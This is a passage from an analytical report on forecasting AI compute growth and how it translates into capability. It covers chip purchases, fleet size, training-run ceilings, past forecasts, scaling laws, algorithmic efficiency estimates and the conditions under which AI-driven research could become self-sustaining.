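| Change | Purchases in year three | Difference | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6× | – | – |
| Optical links cut costs by 7%, once | 17.8× | +8% | 0.9 |
| Chip prices rise by 20% | 13.8× | −17% | 2.3 |
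| One chip generation arrives a year late | 11.1× | −33% | 5.2 |
| Performance per dollar grows 1.2× a year | 8.5× | −49% | 8.6 |
| Spending grows 1.2× a year | 5.8× | −65% | 13.4 |

The photonics row assumes that every new cluster gets the full saving, so it is an upper limit.

The price row assumes that the budget covers only chips and stays the same in dollars. If the budget instead covers whole data centres, and chips are about a third of the cost, a 20% rise in chip prices reduces the computing bought by about 6%.

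For the late generation, the test assumes that performance per dollar stays a year behind schedule. The Blackwell figures can be used to check the size of this effect. Suppose Blackwell had arrived a year later and taken 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 instead of 79%, with buyers spending the difference on H100s. Based on Epoch AI's scores for each chip, average performance per dollar would have been 1.57 instead of 2.32. That is 32% lower, close to the 33% in the table.

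A delay does less harm if the following generation still arrives on time. Purchases in the third year would then be unaffected, and the company's fleet would be smaller only because it bought less compute in the year of the delay.

The effects in the last two rows compound every year, so they matter more than any of the single events above them. A forecaster with limited time should focus on the budget.

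### Errors that come together

Changing one input at a time can mislead because a shortage affects prices and quantities at once. Suppose a company plans to buy 100 systems at $1 million each. A memory shortage raises the price to $1.2 million, and the supplier can deliver only 75, so the company spends $90 million instead of $100 million.

A forecaster who adjusted only for the price would predict 83 systems. One who subtracted a quarter for the shortage and then a sixth for the price would predict 63, which counts the same shortage twice, since the higher price is part of what rations the 75 systems. The calculation should be

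quantity = the lesser of (budget ÷ price) and (systems available)

In this example, spending falls along with performance per dollar. If the supplier could deliver 90 systems, the company would buy only 83, using its full $100 million budget. If it then raised its budget to buy all 90, it would spend $108 million, more than it had planned to spend, for fewer systems than it had planned to buy. TrendForce's increase in its 2027 spending forecast is similar because it came mainly from higher prices and shortages. A forecaster who combined the higher budget with the old price-performance trend would project more computing, even though the budget rose because each system had become more expensive.

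Correlation also changes the width of a forecast's range. Over three years, moving from central to low growth divides compute by 1.95 for performance per dollar and by 2.84 for spending. If a and b are the logarithms of these two factors and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

combined error = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

| Correlation (ρ) | Divide the central estimate by | Low estimate for year three |
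|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.8× |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.7× |
| 1 | 5.6 | 3.0× |

Treating the errors in unit cost and spending as independent makes the low case too optimistic if a single event, such as a conflict that stopped chip production in Taiwan, could worsen both. A fall in demand for AI would instead have opposing effects, because spending would drop but chip makers would probably cut their prices, so each dollar would buy more compute.

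### From purchases to a working fleet

Purchases add to the chips that companies already own:

working fleet = chips sold so far − chips awaiting installation − chips retired

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that this total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million were sold that year. The table adds three years of purchases to the 20 million, in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year.

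| Yearly growth in spending | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 70 | 115 |
| 1.2× | 20 | 44 | 87 | 165 |
| 1.7× | 20 | 54 | 141 | 362 |

If spending stays flat, the total still doubles in the first year and rises nearly sixfold in three. Purchases in 2025 were so large compared with everything sold before that repeating them adds a great deal. A budget freeze would therefore take several years to have its full effect on the size of the fleet.

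The bottom row runs into a shortage of power. It implies purchases of about 221 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Each Rubin GPU is equivalent to nearly nine H100s and needs 2.5 kilowatts, so these purchases would require about 62 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, all AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state. Chips sold in 2028 will be more efficient than Rubin, but even with a 1.5-fold improvement, companies would need to add about 41 gigawatts in a single year. Given the two-year build time, they would need to have started most of that construction by the end of 2026. The row with 1.2-fold growth needs about 22 gigawatts and is more plausible.

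Not all of the chips sold are running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were working at the end of 2025. If it takes two, about 12 million were. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between delivery and first income, which it had cut to weeks by the end of the year. But NVIDIA can record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, which may be well before a cloud company does. A constant lag hardly affects the growth rate, but if the lag lengthened from one quarter to two over a year in which cumulative sales tripled, working compute would grow only about 2.3-fold.

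Retirements matter less for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them out because chips last for years and recent sales make up most of the total. An earlier set of quarterly estimates by Epoch AI adds up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023. Scrapping all of them would have reduced the 2025 total by only 8%.

Chip retirements would matter more if growth slowed. If chips last five years and purchases grow by a factor G each year, the chips that retire in a year equal G⁻⁵ of that year's purchases. That fraction is 1% at 2.5-fold annual growth, 13% at 1.5-fold and 40% at 1.2-fold.

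### How much one company or one run can use

Any single developer has only part of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the working fleet at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew faster, by about 4-fold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million.

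A developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's only while others hold chips it can take over. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs grew 4-fold a year while the world's grew 3-fold, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, continued 4-fold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

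For one training run, the largest site gives a rough ceiling. Epoch AI's largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the H100's 8-bit speed of 1.979 petaFLOP/s, 30% utilisation and nine months of running, it could perform

1.5 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.36 × 10^7 seconds = 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP

In 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could do about half as much. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the ceiling is 21 to 42 times that amount. Developers are unlikely to get close to this ceiling, because Colossus 2 also serves Cursor and Anthropic, and few developers would give a whole site to one run for nine months. A three-month run in 16-bit arithmetic on half the site would use about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3.5 times as much as Grok 4.

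Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year, so the ceiling on compute for a single-site run rises 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as training compute has grown. Neither capacity nor run length will grow steadily. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million H100-equivalents around January 2028.

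Run length may soon stop growing too. A developer that starts training later can use better chips and algorithms, so a shorter run that starts later could overtake a long one. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers added chips faster. They could do this by linking several sites, but companies have so far demonstrated that only for smaller runs.

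### How earlier forecasts did

In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her report assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, that this amount would double every 2.5 years, and that a developer would spend $1 billion on one training run by 2025. Two doublings by 2025 give 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so a $1 billion run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26.

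Cotra's compute projection was more accurate than the spending and unit cost estimates behind it, because their errors partly offset each other. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half what she expected, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as she expected. She also assumed that spending would double only every two years after 2025. That looks far too slow next to the 3.5-fold yearly trend, but no known run has yet exceeded Grok 4, so her assumption remains untested.

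In a 2022 paper, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined how long compute could keep growing at the pace of the 2010s. CSET assumed that the compute of the largest run would double every 3.4 months, or grow 11.5-fold a year, and that the price of computing would stay the same. On those assumptions, a run that cost $5 million in 2020 would cost about $12 trillion in 2026. CSET argued from results like this that growth had to slow. Growth did slow, though only to a still very fast 5-fold a year. The constant price was the weaker assumption, because compute per dollar growing 1.43-fold a year would have risen more than 8-fold in those six years.

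Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) conservatively estimated how large a training run each bottleneck would allow, assuming runs of two to nine months. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's compute, would be feasible by 2030. From mid-2025, training compute would reach that level in early 2029 if it kept growing 5-fold a year, or in early 2030 at 3.6-fold. The largest run Colossus 2 could support is already about a tenth of that size. None of the study's estimates has clearly proved wrong, but they describe what would be possible, and developers may choose smaller runs.

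The compute forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 projected that the world's AI computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That implies 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and 16 million working. Here, too, errors offset each other, because Epoch AI's figures imply a lower starting point, nearer 9 million, and faster growth, about 3-fold in 2025. If growth stays above 2.25-fold a year, the total will reach 100 million before December 2027.

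Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which uses data up to mid-2025, predicted that compute growth would soon slow. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, but building a very large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. The article estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time, then tripled from about $16 billion in 2025 to a planned $50 billion in 2026. The slowdown did not come as soon as predicted, partly because OpenAI rents its chips and cloud companies had started building earlier. Those companies now need new power plants and chip factories to sustain that growth, so the longest delays the article estimated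 may still be to come.

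## Turning a compute projection into a capability forecast

More compute usually makes a model more capable, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and better algorithms raise capability without new hardware. So a forecaster has to estimate how strongly capability responds to compute, how fast algorithms are improving, and whether they would keep improving if compute grew more slowly.

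### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and training data. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the basic version is still the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = floor + a ÷ parameters^α + b ÷ tokens^β

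Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and the floor is the part that no amount of training can remove. Researchers fit the other four constants to data. Each doubling of parameters or tokens reduces the loss by less than the previous doubling did.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two:

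effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Growth factors multiply, so if training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic" is a loose term for these efficiency gains, because they also include better training data.

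### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, it combines at least four benchmark scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. At 14 points a year, the error on one score equals about three months of progress in either direction.

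Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) adds 6.5 points, so each doubling adds about 4.5:

yearly ECI gain = 4.5 × log₂(compute growth × efficiency growth)

With 5-fold growth in compute and 3-fold growth in efficiency, the formula gives 17.6 points a year. The observed rate is 14, so at least one of these numbers is too high for the recent period.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. Its time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI from April 2024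 and by 40% on the time horizon from October 2024.

A set of tasks can't measure a time horizon much longer than its longest tasks. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its score depends on a handful of failures. Longer tasks would help, but preparing them is slow because someone has to find out how long a person takes to complete them. A forecast of month-long horizons therefore extends the trend far beyond the lengths of the tasks used to establish it.

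### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of efficiency growth mostly fall between 2-fold and 10-fold a year, but some are far higher. The lowest in the table is from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual methods by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Other researchers cite Ho and colleagues' 2024 study most, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* introduced the method behind the ECI. The highest estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

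| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at about 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Progress in time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Progress on many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
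| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | – |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI tracks the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least compute. Many of them rely on distillation from a larger "teacher" model, and they look very efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. A developer building the first model at a new level of capability has no such teacher, so a catch-up rate is too high for forecasting the frontier.

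The data are also thin, because developers rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. With so few models, one release can distort a trend. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, efficiency would rise about 240 million-fold in a year (5^12). More complex statistical models avoid such results but require stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make their estimated rate of progress as much as nine times too fast.

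### Gains that depend on scale

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, a 5-fold increase in compute would roughly double it without any new method.

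Earlier work estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scales. They attribute much of the rest to methods whose benefit grows with compute. But their experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI warns that applying the results at 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a forecast:

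capability = the lesser of (A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until T also rises. Better algorithms could therefore accumulate during a hardware slowdown without producing much better models.

Better data is a competing explanation for the measured gains, and it fits recent years better. Epoch AI notes that capability kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which larger training runs can't easily explain.

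### Why past data can't separate the causes

Compute, algorithms and spending have grown together. A larger budget pays for more chips, more researchers and better data at the same time, and staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. As a result, very different combinations of these factors can explain the same gain of 14 points a year. Each row below assumes training compute grew 5-fold a year. The last column shows the yearly gain if compute growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency kept growing at the same pace.

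| ECI points per doubling of compute | Efficiency growth needed to explain the past | Future ECI gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.7× | 9.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.2× | 10.5 |
| 2.8 | 6.4× | 11.2 |
| 2.0 | 26× | 12.0 |

The value in the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated it by comparing ECI scores with training compute across models. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. If the comparison doesn't account for release dates, it attributes some of the gain from algorithms to compute, and the true value is lower.

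The 5-fold growth rate is uncertain for this period too. If training compute hadn't grown at all since 2024, the first row would need efficiency growth of 8.6-fold a year.

Efficiency gains might slow if compute grows more slowly, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so small experiments aren't enough. Slower hardware progress would then reduce capability both by making training runs smaller and by slowing research.

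### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built this second effect into a forecast. They assume that a power of effective compute determines the time horizon, and that experimental compute (E) is the only input to algorithmic research:

growth of A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. Training and experimental compute have grown roughly in step, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If one halves, so does the other.

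At that slower rate, horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month (21 days) requires 4.4 doublings, so it would take 61 months instead of 31. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The study tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which developers had varied the compute but not the algorithms. Horizons increased with compute at nearly the same rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within them. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, though adjusting for how efficiently each model used its data improved the fit to 95%. Two families are a small sample, and a linear trend within them doesn't prove that algorithms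 depend on compute.

The forecast used OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, in which spending growth slows from about 2028. It assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with returns to compute levelling off | 7 years |
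| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans considerably, so the same model would now give shorter delays. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

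### From slower compute growth to a delay

The ECI formula gives a rough estimate of how much any compute path would delay a given score. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the best score will have risen 28 points, which would take two years at 14 points a year. Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year, made up of 1.4-fold growth in run length, 2.5-fold growth in hourly cost and 1.43-fold growth in compute per dollar. The table shows the delays if one or two of these grow more slowly. The first delay assumes that efficiency keeps growing at its own pace, and the second assumes that it slows in proportion to compute.

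| Change | Yearly compute growth | Delay, efficiency unaffected | Delay, efficiency slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar grows 1.2× | 4.2× | 2 months | 3 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 4 months | 6 months |
| Runs stop getting longer and hourly cost grows 1.75× | 2.5× | 11 months | 18 months |
| Training compute stops growing | 1× | About 6 years | Never reached |

In the third row, compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, which is one doubling fewer. That lowers the yearly gain by 4.5 points, from 14 to 9.5, so a 28-point gain takes 2.95 years. If efficiency growth slows in proportion, the yearly gain is 14 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5, or 8 points, and a 28-point gain takes 3.5 years.

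The example assumes that gains of 14 points a year would otherwise have continued, that each doubling is worth 4.5 points at every scale, and that compute growth slows immediately and stays slow. It also assumes that efficiency responds at once, that developers spend the same share of their compute on final training runs, and that they release each model when it is ready. If each doubling were worth fewer points, the delays in the third column would be shorter, but those in the fourth would not.

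On these assumptions, a marked slowdown in chip improvement costs only a few months over two years. Slower growth in spending matters much more.

### Whether AI can speed up its own development

These delays could shrink if AI systems take over much of the research. Better models would then find better algorithms, which would produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate even if human labour and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

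return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been about 3-fold a year, so the return is about 1. For a one-point gain in the ECI to lead to another full point through better algorithms, it must then raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

The best available evidence is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a speedup of 9% per point. At that rate, each point gained leads to a little over half a point more, which in turn leads to about a third of a point, and so on until the effect dies out.

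They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Human work is also only part of research. If researchers' salaries are a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, quadrupling their output multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and most of the gain may be recent. If all of it came after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, the average since then would be about 20% a point, above the threshold.

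The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly efficiency growth | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold growth, the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort is probably growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

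The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore reasonable but fragile. METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" in a note on the paper, and the note's two authors say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if acceleration starts, it may not last. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI may also improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, and more slowly at the messier tasks that make up much of the economy.

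### What each view assumes about chips and budgets

Epoch AI describes AI progress as dominated by scale. For its trends to continue through 2030, the cost of training runs would have to keep rising 3.5-fold a year while chips keep improving, so this view depends heavily on budgets. How much scale dominates also depends on the estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute when efficiency triples each year, but only 41% when efficiency grows 10-fold. The claim that scale dominates is easier to defend if many of the efficiency gains come from larger runs.

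Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning points to slower progress. If matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, a developer whose training compute grows 5-fold a year would need nearly six years to get there. Chip improvements of 49% a year would take 23 years to provide that increase on their own, so larger budgets would have to supply most of it. But, as Epoch AI objects, a better training method could change the ratio.

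Some forecasters expect acceleration with much less hardware. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed human ability. The scenario's compute forecast had the world's AI computing growing only about 2.25-fold a year, so most of the acceleration has to come from software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software alone can sustain this self-improvement, hardware constraints become irrelevant. Chip prices and budgets would then matter only until the self-improvement began.

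Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents evidence that AI is already speeding up research. Cunningham and colleagues report two of its figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this is a poor measure of research progress because agents can write a lot of code that adds little. Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

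Epoch AI's *AI software progress* is an outside check on OpenAI. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. The increase is real, but it comes from one software project, so it is weak evidence of how quickly better algorithms appear.

Neither finding shows that research can do without more compute. Epoch AI's article on algorithmic progress predicts that compute will remain a strong limit, and gives only about a 15% chance to extreme cases such as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

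### When capability departs from compute

Over a year or less, a compute projection can miss capability by a wide margin, partly because of developers' safety decisions. If ECI scores rise 14 points a year, a two-week pause in training lowers a developer's score by about half a point, too little to detect in the index. Holding back a finished model for six months would leave the developer's best public score about 7 points lower than expected from its compute, although the developer could still use the stronger model for research.

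Developers can also move compute from training to inference. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher who works 250 days a year would spend $150,000 annually. Chips running these agents can't train the next model at the same time, so the shift delays capability gains unless the agents speed up research enough to compensate. Extra inference can also raise a model's scores directly by letting it reason for longer. Effective compute omits this gain because it counts only training.

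A single advance in methods can have a larger effect than either. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 that August, though it probably used less training compute. At 4.5 points per doubling, that gain equals a nearly sevenfold increase in effective compute in just over five months. A forecast based on training compute alone would have predicted a lower score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.
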